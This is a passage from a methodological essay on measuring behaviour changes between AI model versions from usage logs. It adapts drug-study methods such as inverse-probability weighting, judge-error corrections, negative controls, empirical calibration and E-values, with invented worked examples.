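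*Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports a delay of this kind in data from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The data cover developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developers first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty, then moved on to harder tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple messages increased by 22% and complex ones by 68%. The study had no comparison group without the new models, so other changes at these companies may have contributed, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Still, a lag of a month or more is plausible for teams that have to reorganise their work.

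### When yesterday's answer affects today's choice

Adaptation is harder to account for when users can switch versions repeatedly, because the answer a user gets today affects tomorrow's task and may affect which version they choose for it.

Drug researchers call this time-varying confounding. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* gives the example of antidepressants. A woman's depression affects whether she takes the drug later in pregnancy, so researchers want to adjust for it. But her depression also depends on whether she took the drug earlier, so adjusting for it in the standard way gives a biased result.

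Suppose a coin toss assigns 2,000 coding projects to version A or B for the first week. By the end of that week, 40% of the projects on A are stuck, compared with 20% of those on B. Developers then choose a version for the second week, picking B for 80% of the stuck projects and 25% of the others. The analyst wants to know how many projects people would abandon in the second week if they used B for both weeks instead of A.

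| Version in both weeks | State after week 1 | Projects | Abandoned | Weight | Weighted projects | Weighted abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stuck | 80 | 40 (50%) | 10 | 800 | 400 |
| A | On track | 450 | 45 (10%) | 2.67 | 1,200 | 120 |
| B | Stuck | 160 | 64 (40%) | 2.5 | 400 | 160 |
| B | On track | 200 | 10 (5%) | 8 | 1,600 | 80 |

The raw rates are 85 of 530 (16%) for A and 74 of 360 (21%) for B. B looks worse because developers kept giving it the projects that were stuck.

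If we standardise on the state after week 1, B now looks better than A, but by too little. Overall, 30% of projects were stuck, and applying that share to both versions gives 22% for A and 15.5% for B. Giving both versions the same share of stuck projects removes one of B's advantages, which is that fewer of its projects get stuck.

Inverse-probability weighting over time avoids both errors. Each project counts in inverse proportion to the probability of the versions it actually received:

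weight = 1 / [P(version in week 1) × P(version in week 2, given week 1's version and result)]

A stuck project had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 probability of using A in both weeks, so each one that did counts as ten projects. The weights correct for the developers' selection in week 2 but keep 40% of A's projects and 20% of B's in the stuck group. The weighted abandonment rates are 520 of 2,000 (26%) for A and 240 of 2,000 (12%) for B. Using B instead of A throughout therefore prevents 14 abandoned projects in every 100, about twice the estimate from the ordinary adjustment.

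The ordinary correction can hide an effect completely. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which treatment at both of two visits lowers patients' risk from 66% to 48%. Ordinary standardisation gives 59% with and without treatment. Shinozaki and Suzuki show that weighting and the g-formula both recover the right answer. The g-formula averages the risks using the share of patients in each state after their earlier treatment. In the coding example, the g-formula for B gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

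Both methods assume that at every decision, the log contains everything that affects both the choice of version and the outcome. A developer's private hunch that a bug will be hard breaks this assumption, as it does in a single comparison, but here it can happen every week. Both methods also need overlap at every decision, and the weights can become very large because the probabilities multiply. Someone who used a version with a 10% chance of being chosen four weeks in a row would count as 10,000 people. Analysts can limit this by studying a few weekly periods instead of every session, but they then lose the order of events within each week.

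### How long after a launch to measure

The best time to measure depends on which effect the analyst wants. The first few sessions with a new version come closest to isolating the model's effect, because people still bring mostly their old tasks and habits. But those sessions also contain the most curiosity, confusion and retries of tasks that the old version failed. Running both versions on stored prompts avoids some of these problems.

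The first two weeks are probably too early to measure the total effect, which includes users' adaptation. Users' phrasing may settle within a few sessions, but developers using Cursor took four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks, and the early rise in corrections in Google's design tool had disappeared by the end of its 54-day test. Sadeghi and colleagues generally recommend continuing a test until the effect stabilises. Some drawbacks may take even longer to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that Cursor increased open-source projects' speed in the short term and their complexity in the long term.

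An analyst can group results by weeks since each account's first session with the new version, and plot the difference from a comparison group on the same dates. Each point should also show how many of the original accounts are still active, because a drop in the failure rate may not be an improvement if a third of users left over the same period. Once the line levels off, the analyst can report its value as the total effect for the users who remain. The line often won't have time to level off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a developer who needed six weeks to adapt to the first would have had only a few weeks of settled use before the second arrived.

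## Is the behaviour measured the same way in both versions?

The examples so far have assumed that every failure is labelled correctly, but the labels in real logs usually come from another language model, called a judge, which can make mistakes. Two versions' answers can differ in style, length and format, so the judge may make more mistakes on one version than on the other. The measured failure rates will then differ even if the versions behave alike.

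Drug researchers call a similar problem detection bias. It arises when doctors are more likely to notice an illness in one group of patients than in another. Horwitz and Feinstein (1978), in *Alternative Analytic Methods for Case-Control Studies of Estrogens and Endometrial Cancer*, argued that it had inflated the link between oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, which leads to an examination that can find a cancer nobody would otherwise have noticed. Later research confirmed that oestrogen taken alone does raise the risk, so detection explained only part of the link. In an AI log, longer answers could similarly inflate the count of false claims, because they give a judge more sentences to mistake for false ones.

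### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

A well-known dispute shows how much scoring can matter even when users and tasks stay the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent identical questions to the March and June releases of GPT-4. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that a practice website accepted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June.

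*Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) pointed out that the June release had begun wrapping its code in the formatting marks that chat windows use to display code properly. The test submitted each answer with the marks, so correct programs failed. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, and the June release passed 70% of the problems. The original 10% pass rate still matters to someone whose software runs the model's output unedited, but it doesn't measure how well the model writes code.

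In another test, which asked whether a number was prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. All the numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not prime and concluded that the March release nearly always guessed "prime" and the June release nearly always guessed "not prime". When Chen and colleagues used an even mix, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The choice of questions therefore explains much, but not all, of the original drop.

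### A false rise in a rare behaviour

Small differences in a judge's error rates between versions matter most when the behaviour is rare. In the invented example below, 0.1% of each version's answers are bad, and the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the old version's good answers and 0.2% of the new version's.

| Per million answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
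| Bad answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bad answers flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 999 | 1,998 |
| All flagged answers | 1,899 (0.19%) | 2,898 (0.29%) |

The measured rate rises by about half, although nothing has changed and the judge labels at least 99.7% of each version's answers correctly.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. They calculate that, with the old version's figures, the measured rate would be 90% too high. They therefore write the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. Missed cases matter less for rare behaviours. For example, if the judge caught only 80% of the new version's bad answers, that version's measured rate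 would fall by 0.01 points.

For common behaviours, missed cases affect the measured rate more than false alarms do. If 9% of answers are sycophantic, the extra false alarms raise the measured rate by about 0.09 percentage points, while a fall in detection from 90% to 80% lowers it by 0.9 points.

A good overall score for the judge doesn't rule out such differences. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that checked whether models made claims about invented cities, films and scientists. Its F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1. But the share of good answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 answers for each kind, chance could explain that range.

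A check on 300 matched cases gave stronger evidence. Compared with a neutral prompt, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points in the scorer's ratings, but by 2.3 points in a second rater's. Both were language models, so the check shows that their disagreement varied by prompt, but not which was right.

### Each version needs its own human-checked sample

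As with task labels, a human-checked sample lets the analyst correct for the judge's errors. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. For the old version in the example, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%. For the new version, using the judge's error rates on that version's answers, the result is also 0.1%.

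Checking only the old version would halve the work, but applying its error rates to both versions would give the new version a corrected rate of 0.21%. The false rise would then be more than 100%, so the correction would make the comparison worse.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's error rates on one set of answers can be reused for another if its mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the mistakes also depend on which model wrote the answer. It uses exam questions with known answers, so the true gap between two models is also known. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in biology, in percentage points, according to two judges.

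| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judges could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. With Mistral Large as a judge, r − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's (guessing gives 0 and perfect judgement gives 1). The correction divides by r − f, so a small value magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Separate samples removed most of the bias, but the margins of error were around 50 points.

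PPI++ is a different correction that starts from the human labels:

estimate = bad rate in the human sample + λ × (judge's rate in the log − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on what people found. This method was the only one that correctly identified which model was ahead, though it overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends it for comparisons, with a separate sample for each model. Successive versions from one company, labelled by a strong judge, will probably differ less than these two models did. Still, in mathematics, where the judges' error rates for the two models were not clearly different, the shared correction put Gemma behind by 5.7 to 8.9 points when the two were almost level.

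Checking a separate sample from each version can take a lot of work when the behaviour is rare. If people checked 10,000 good answers from each version in the earlier example, they would expect to find only about 10 false alarms for the old version and 20 for the new one. The margin of error on the corrected difference would be about 0.12 percentage points, more than the true rate.

Checking only the answers that the judge flagged takes less work. About 47% of the old version's flagged answers are actually bad, compared with 31% of the new version's. Multiplying each share by that version's measured rate gives 0.09% for both. With 500 flagged answers checked per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.015 percentage points.

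This shortcut leaves out the bad answers that the judge missed. The analyst can look for them by checking more of the answers that a separate model scores as risky, then weighting the results to represent the whole log. At Pinterest, this kind of sampling raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

### Judges that favour long answers or their own family

Several recent experiments show which features of an answer can sway a judge. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 newspaper articles and four judges choose between pairs of summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as the article, the slightly longer one won 57%.

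Longer answers may be better, so *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on pairs in which the longer answer had extra words but no more substance. Three favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter one. Format had a larger effect. When the content was the same, four of the five judges chose the answer with headings and bullet points over plain prose 73–97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average, though they compared only 30 pairs. A new version that uses more bullet points could therefore score higher without better content.

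Judges may also favour answers from their own model or family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. Both rankings are of the same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the gap. The gap ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

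*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with four older families of open-weight models and 9,312 judgements. Support for an answer was 6.7 points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it, although no judge assessed its own answers. The effect did not shrink after adjusting for which answer people preferred, but it shrank by 61% after adjusting for how predictable the text was to the judge, so familiarity may account for much of it.

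Other results are mixed. Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and the reverse in Llama 3 8B. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), a study of how models handle medical misconceptions, switching the judge to Claude Opus 4.5 changed the rates by less than 4% on average.

Most of these judges ranked answers or chose between them, whereas labelling a log usually means deciding yes or no about one answer, so the bias may not carry over. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, is closer to log labelling. In 7,489 decisions, judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own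 family.

If a company uses one of its own models to judge two versions of a model, any bias towards the company's model family should largely cancel out. It may not cancel if the judge is one of the two versions, because the judge may favour its own answers. Ansari and colleagues could not separate this bias from the bias towards the family, so a judge from another company is safer.

### Labelling both versions together

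An analyst can remove some of these differences by labelling both versions at the same time:

1. Draw a random sample of answers from each version and shuffle them together.
2. Remove version names, dates and any formatting that has nothing to do with the behaviour.
3. Label everything in one run, with a single release of the judge and the same instructions.
4. Have people label a random part of each version's sample, without telling them the version or the expected result.

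The third step means relabelling old answers instead of reusing last year's labels. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep using the same version of the judge when they can, and periodically relabel older content as the rules change. Relabelling is possible only while the old text exists, so a company that plans to change judges should have the old and new judges label the same sample before it deletes the text.

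Hiding model names may not reduce the self-preference of language-model judges. When Ansari and colleagues hid which model had written each answer, the average self-preference was 1.24 places, compared with 1.15 on the same questions with the names shown. The judges were apparently responding to style. A fixed judge can also make different mistakes on each version, as in the rare-behaviour example, so the human check is still necessary.

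### Ratings from a few users

Some analysts avoid judges and count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead, but few people leave them. In Google's design tool, users gave a thumbs-down to fewer than 3 screens in 10,000. Users may also have different reasons for rating each version. For example, if the new version's warmer tone makes satisfied users more likely to leave a rating, its share of thumbs-up ratings could rise even if each version gives 1,000 bad answers out of 10,000.

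| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers with a thumbs-up | 90 of 9,000 (1%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| Bad answers with a thumbs-down | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |
| Thumbs-down as a share of ratings | 36% | 22% |

The new version looks much better even though its answers are no better. Frauen and colleagues point out that people may also be less likely to rate long or difficult examples, which would distort a comparison if one version gets more of them.

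Ratings also show what people liked, which can differ from what was good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Labelling a random sample of all answers, rated or not, avoids both problems.

### Outcomes that never reach the log

A user who gets a bad answer may close the window without commenting. An analyst who counts only complaints or corrections will miss that failure. But the answer is still in the log, so a judge can label it without knowing how the user reacted.

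That doesn't work when the outcome depends on something that happened later, such as whether the code ran on the user's computer. In that case, the analyst can calculate bounds by assuming first that none of the unknown cases failed, and then that all of them did.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a known outcome | 900 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Failures among them | 45 (5%) | 38 (4%) |
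| Failure rate if no unknown task failed | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| Failure rate if every unknown task failed | 14.5% | 8.8% |

B's failure rate could be anywhere from 10.7 points lower than A's to 4.3 points higher. That range is wide, but the analyst can still check how different the unknown tasks would have to be to reverse the result. If 20% of A's unknown tasks failed, more than 54% of B's unknown tasks would have to fail for B to be worse overall. The analyst can then consider whether anything about B would make that plausible.

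A judge may also fail to label some answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, one judge's safety filter blocked the labelling of some answers, disproportionately those that violated human rights. Dropping unlabelled answers would therefore make a version look safer than it is, especially if it produced more of the worst ones. The analyst should report how many answers were blocked for each version and send them to another judge or a person.

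Sometimes a field disappears from the log, as the reasoning text did from Claude Code's local transcripts in March 2026. A judge that reads the reasoning in old sessions but not in new ones has more evidence against the old version. Deleting the reasoning from the old sessions before labelling gives the judge the same information about both. The analyst can also label the old sessions with and without the reasoning to see how many cases the judge misses without it. Some behaviours can't be measured at all without the reasoning, such as the model stating something as true after identifying it as untrue in its reasoning.

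## How can an analyst test for bias that remains?

After choosing a comparison group, matching dates, adjusting for tasks and checking labels, an analyst has an estimate with a 95% confidence interval. The interval reflects only random error from the limited sample, not any bias that the design failed to remove.

Suppose versions A and B would both fail on 4% of the same tasks, but B still gets slightly harder ones, which raises its measured rate to 4.3%. A typical interval for the difference would be:

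| Tasks per version | 95% interval for the difference | Contains the true value, zero? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.25 to +0.85 points | Yes |
| 100,000 | +0.13 to +0.47 points | No |
| 1,000,000 | +0.24 to +0.36 points | No |

More data makes a biased estimate look more certain without removing the bias. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in medical research, where larger databases have produced narrower confidence intervals but not more trustworthy estimates.

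### Balance and overlap

Some checks need no outcomes at all, so the analyst can do them first. After matching or weighting, the two groups should look alike on everything the log recorded beforehand. A standardised difference measures how far apart they still are:

(average in B − average in A) / √[(variance in B + variance in A) / 2]

If paying accounts send 30% of B's weighted requests and 24% of A's, the result is 0.06 / 0.44, or about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is a sign that the adjustment needs more work. A significance test is less useful because in a log with millions of rows, even a trivial difference is significant.

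To check overlap, the analyst can plot the propensity scores of both groups and look for ranges that contain only one version. The weights deserve a look too. If w is the weight of each request, the effective sample size is:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 9,900 of a version's 10,000 requests have a weight of 1 each and the other 100 have a weight of 100 each. The effective sample size is about 392, so the 10,000 requests give roughly as much information as 392 equally weighted ones.

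Groups can pass both checks and still differ in something that nobody recorded.

### Comparisons whose true effect is zero

A negative control is an outcome or comparison for which the analyst knows the true effect is zero. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, something other than the treatment produced it. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit a 2010 paper by Lipsitch and colleagues with popularizing the term in epidemiology. According to the 2010 paper, the control must have no causal link to the thing under study and must be open to the same biases as the real comparison.

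A negative control outcome takes the place of the real outcome, and a negative control exposure takes the place of the suspected cause. Schuemie and colleagues describe a study of childhood illnesses and multiple sclerosis that also tested three negative control exposures (a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy). None of these should cause multiple sclerosis, but two showed a statistically significant association with it, which suggests that the study was biased.

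Traits of the first message in a user's first session with either version make good control outcomes, because the model's answers can't have affected them. The analyst repeats the whole analysis but replaces the outcome "the agent abandoned the task" with, say, "the first message mentions an earlier failed attempt". If 12% of version B's first messages mention one after all the adjustments, compared with 8% of version A's, people are probably still bringing harder problems to B.

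The analyst must not have adjusted for the trait, since adjusting would make the groups match on it automatically. The control is also most reliable when people don't know which version they are using, since the name alone may change what they ask for.

As a control exposure, an analyst can compare one model version with itself. The analyst can pick an arbitrary date midway through version A's use and compare the fortnights before and after it, as if a new version had come out that day. To test for bias from who upgrades, the analyst can take people who moved from A to B in May and compare their April sessions with those of people who stayed on A. Everyone was using A in April, so B cannot explain any difference. If, after adjustment, the future switchers still abandoned 0.5 percentage points more of their tasks, the method would wrongly attribute that difference to B.

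The configuration also has to stay the same. With a product that changes as often as Claude Code, an analyst would have to check that no release between the two periods affected the outcome.

### What a failed or passed control means

A single failed control may be due to chance. Even in an unbiased study, an average of one in 20 independent controls should fail at the usual 5% threshold. A control can also fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the main comparison. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) point out in *Negative controls* that measurement error or missing data can produce a false association in the control even when the main comparison has no unmeasured confounding. For example, a classifier that is less accurate on short messages might mislabel the trait of the first message but label the agent's failures correctly.

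For the same reason, an analyst can't subtract the control's false effect from the main estimate. That would be right only if the bias were the same size in both.

An analysis can pass a control test and still be biased. The control estimate may be too imprecise, since an interval from −3 to +3 points can't rule out a bias of 1 point. Two biases in opposite directions may cancel out. The control may also not reflect the confounder that matters. For instance, the length of a first message may not show that a developer has already spent a day on the bug.

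Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that pull an estimate towards zero, such as mislabelled outcomes. A positive control, where the analyst knows there is an effect, works better for these errors. An analyst could add known failures to one version's sample and check whether the analysis detects them.

Drug researchers often leave out the reasoning behind their controls. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which 43.5% did not specify which bias the control was meant to address and only 4.3% explained why it should share the bias of the main comparison. They advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result. When there are several controls, they suggest ranking the controls beforehand by how well each meets the assumptions, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out when the results are averaged.

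### Simulated users who change with the treatment

Some developers test a new version on simulated users, which are language models that play people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used negative controls in *The Illusion of Intervention* to show that such a test may not be a perfect experiment, even though the same simulated person can talk to both versions. Their study included no real users, so it is not evidence of how real people respond to a new version.

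The problem arises because a short description leaves most of a person's traits unspecified. Lin and colleagues imagine a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. A difference in satisfaction between the two conversations could then arise because the model played a different man in each.

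Six models simulated the users. Most runs had 100 simulated people, described only by age and sex, with 30 trials each under both treatments. Gemini 3 Flash simulated only 10 people, with five trials each. In the survey test, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border enforcement a priority, then answered a question about illegal immigration. In two other tests, an AI assistant praised or criticized a book or film, and the simulated person said how likely they were to read or watch it.

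The negative controls included race, citizenship, political party and, in the book and film tests, whether the person had heard of the title before. A book recommendation can't change a real person's race. Lin and colleagues asked about each control in a separate branch of the conversation, then measured how much the answers differed between treatments:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |share giving each answer under treatment 1 − share under treatment 0|

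If a simulated person answers "Democrat" in 50% of trials under one treatment and 70% under the other, and "Republican" in the rest, the distance is 0.2. Before any correction, the distances were substantial across models and datasets, except in the film test, where they were very small for the two models Lin and colleagues call the smallest and oldest, perhaps because these were worse at inferring a consistent character.

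Chance alone can produce a distance above zero, so such a distance is not enough to show a change. With 30 answers per treatment to a question that splits people evenly between two options, the average distance would be about 0.10 even if nothing had changed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this upward bias. They also gave each simulated person more characteristics, identical under both treatments, and the results are stronger evidence of a change. In the survey test the distances eventually shrank, and in all three tests the estimated effect of the treatment changed at first and then levelled off. If the simulated people had already been the same under both treatments, adding these details should have made little difference.

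In the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the distances for several models. Adding religion and then questions closely related to the topic reduced them. Analyses of real logs carry a similar risk, because adjusting for some confounders but not others can increase the total bias. In the book and film tests, the correction worked for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B.

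### Measuring how far a method errs

One or two controls can reveal a bias but give a poor idea of its usual size. Empirical calibration uses many controls to estimate how far a method's results tend to be from the true values, then corrects the confidence interval accordingly.

Schuemie and colleagues tested for remaining bias by repeating four studies of drugs and internal bleeding. For each study they chose 50 outcomes that the drugs should not affect, such as ingrowing toenails in the comparison of two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin. The true ratio between the drugs for these outcomes is therefore 1, and about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain 1.

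| Study repeated | Intervals containing 1 before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran and warfarin, no adjustment | 47% | 98% |
| Dabigatran and warfarin, matched on propensity scores | 88% | 94% |
| Antidepressants, patients with bleeding compared with others | 30% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, patients compared with themselves | 60% | 92% |

Of the two original studies of blood thinners, the unadjusted one implied 54% less bleeding on dabigatran and the matched one found 28% more. When Schuemie and colleagues repeated them, calibration made the unadjusted study's confidence interval much wider but hardly changed the matched study's. The disagreement between the two results shrank because the less reliable method lost most of its apparent precision.

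In its simplest form, the calculation is:

calibrated interval = (estimate − m) ± 1.96 × √(SE² + s²)

m is the method's average error on the controls, s is how much that error varies after allowing for chance, and SE is the ordinary standard error. For ratios, the calculation uses logarithms. The full method also lets m and s depend on the size of the true effect. To estimate that dependence, Schuemie and colleagues made positive controls by adding simulated cases to the real data. For example, doubling the number of ingrowing toenail cases among patients on dabigatran gives a true ratio of 2.

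A developer could build a set of controls from past releases:

1. Find periods when a version and its configuration did not change.
2. Place a sham launch date in the middle of each period, or split the version's users into people who later upgraded early and people who upgraded late.
3. Run exactly the analysis planned for the real launch.
4. Use the results, which should all be zero, to estimate m and s.

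Five past versions with six separate periods each would give 30 comparisons, which Schuemie and colleagues think may be enough. Suppose the errors average +0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the real launch shows a rise in abandoned tasks of 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.05. The ordinary interval is 0.40 to 0.60, and the calibrated one is −0.39 to 1.19. Ten times as much data from the new launch would narrow the calibrated interval by only about 0.01 points at each end, so the developer would need a less biased method to learn more.

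Sham launches have no publicity and no rush of curious users, so real launches probably produce larger errors. The developer can partly make up for this by adding first-message traits from real launches and analysing them separately, because their errors are on a different scale. Comparisons from the same fortnight share holidays and news, so they add less information than the same number of independent comparisons would.

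Calibration relies on the controls having the same range of biases as the real question. Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego tested this in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022). Bots and colleagues summarise their finding that calibration works best when unmeasured confounding is the main problem and the controls share it. Wider intervals also make it easier to miss a real deterioration, so for a serious safety problem, a developer may reasonably investigate before the calibrated interval excludes zero.

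### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The E-value approaches the problem from the other side. It is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result completely, beyond the confounders already adjusted for. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio (RR) above 1:

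E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. The formula gives:

- RR = 1.5: 1.5 + √0.75 ≈ 2.4
- RR = 2: 2 + √2 ≈ 3.4

If B abandons 1.5 times as many tasks as A, a hidden kind of task could account for all of the difference only if it were at least 2.4 times as common in B's traffic and at least 2.4 times as likely to end in abandonment. (One of the two can be weaker if the other is stronger.)

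Usage logs can easily contain confounding strong enough to explain away a result with an E-value of 3. In the earlier invented example where users sent most hard tasks to B, the logged failure rates of 6.6% and 3.6% give a ratio of 1.83 and an E-value of about 3.1. Hard tasks were four times as common in B's traffic and at least five times as likely to fail, which made B look worse even though it was the better version.

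VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, agree that an E-value means little without context and offer no cut-off. They recommend comparing it with the strength of the associations for the confounders that the study measured. In Anthropic's guidance study, for example, sycophancy was nearly three times as common in conversations about relationships as in the whole sample, so a hidden confounder with a similar link to sycophancy would not be surprising. With several unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value would be weak evidence.

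VanderWeele and Mathur were replying to a review of how researchers use E-values. Of the 87 articles reviewed, 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for its confidence interval, and only 34 named a specific confounder the study had missed. The review also raised the concern that researchers report E-values mainly when they support the study's conclusion. VanderWeele and Mathur think journals should require an E-value or a similar analysis in every observational study of cause and effect.

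An analyst should also calculate an E-value for whichever confidence limit is closer to 1. If the interval around an estimate of 1.5 runs from 1.2 to 1.9, the E-value for the lower limit is about 1.7. If the interval includes 1, the E-value is 1, because the result is compatible with no effect even without a confounder. E-values cover only confounding, not other sources of bias such as a judge that makes more mistakes on one version's answers.

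### Shuffling the versions

A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a difference. The analyst shuffles the version labels among comparable accounts, for example those that started in the same week, and repeats the analysis 1,000 times. If only ten of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The labels should be shuffled by account rather than by session, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

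A permutation test, which repeats the analysis with the version labels shuffled, can expose a fault in the code. The shuffled estimates should centre on zero, as they did when Tribbia shuffled quality scores among simulated users. But the test can't detect confounding. Shuffling breaks the link between version and task difficulty as well as the link between version and failure, so a difference caused entirely by harder tasks will look as convincing as one caused by the model.

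### A plan written before the results

An analyst might choose among three comparison groups, four sets of adjustments, two ways of counting failures and two lengths of follow-up, which makes 48 possible analyses. Even if the versions are identical and there is no bias, two or three of the 48 should be statistically significant at the 5% level on average. An analyst who tries many of them and reports the most striking result will mislead readers, perhaps without meaning to.

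Baumeister and colleagues recommend registering the protocol before the analysis begins. For model releases, the analyst can write it even earlier, before the new version exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models to produce or label data commit to an analysis and then run it on the next model to come out, which they can't have tried in advance. The drawback is having to wait for a release, but a comparison of versions has to wait anyway, because the new version's logs don't exist until then.

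In the plan, the analyst should specify the main outcome, comparison group, adjustments and controls, and what to do if a control fails. Sham launches are a good way to test the plan. After the real launch, the analyst can check balance, overlap and first messages before looking at failure rates.

Two reporting standards from medicine show what to publish afterwards. The first, TARGET, was published on 3 September 2025 (CAUSALab, *TARGET 2025 Guidelines Published in JAMA*) and has 21 items for studies that imitate a target trial. According to *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline*, researchers must specify each part of the trial and how they reproduced it with the data, and the guideline encourages them to state and test their assumptions. Hansford, McAuley and Cashin (2025), in *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions*, cite a sample of 200 drug studies,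 70% of which had at least one bias caused by their design.

The second standard is RECORD-PE, by Langan and colleagues, which adds 15 items on drug research to two older checklists. Many of the combined items have a close equivalent for AI logs:

| What drug researchers report | Equivalent for model versions |
|---|---|
| Entry criteria, in the order applied, and how many people remained | Rules for including accounts, with the number left after each |
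| All codes that define the drugs and outcomes | Version names, configurations and the judge's full instructions |
| Studies that validated those codes | Human-checked samples from each version |
| How the study handled people who took more than one of the drugs | How it handled sessions that two versions answered |
| A diagram of washout and follow-up periods | The same diagram, with the dates of releases and product changes |

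A study can be biased even if its report is complete. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against using TARGET to score a study's quality or risk of bias. But outside readers can rarely rerun an analysis of a company's private logs, so the reported details may be all they have to judge it by.

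## How closely do observational comparisons match randomised ones?

The checks in the previous section can reveal some biases, but they can't show that an estimate is right. To find out how often observational estimates are right, researchers answer the same question with both a randomised experiment and ordinary records, then compare the results. They have done this for prescription drugs, a Windows feature, online adverts and links shared on Facebook. None of these tests compared language models, but three of the four used software logs in which people or programs decided who got the feature, advert or link, much as they decide who gets which model version.

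### Thirty-two drug trials

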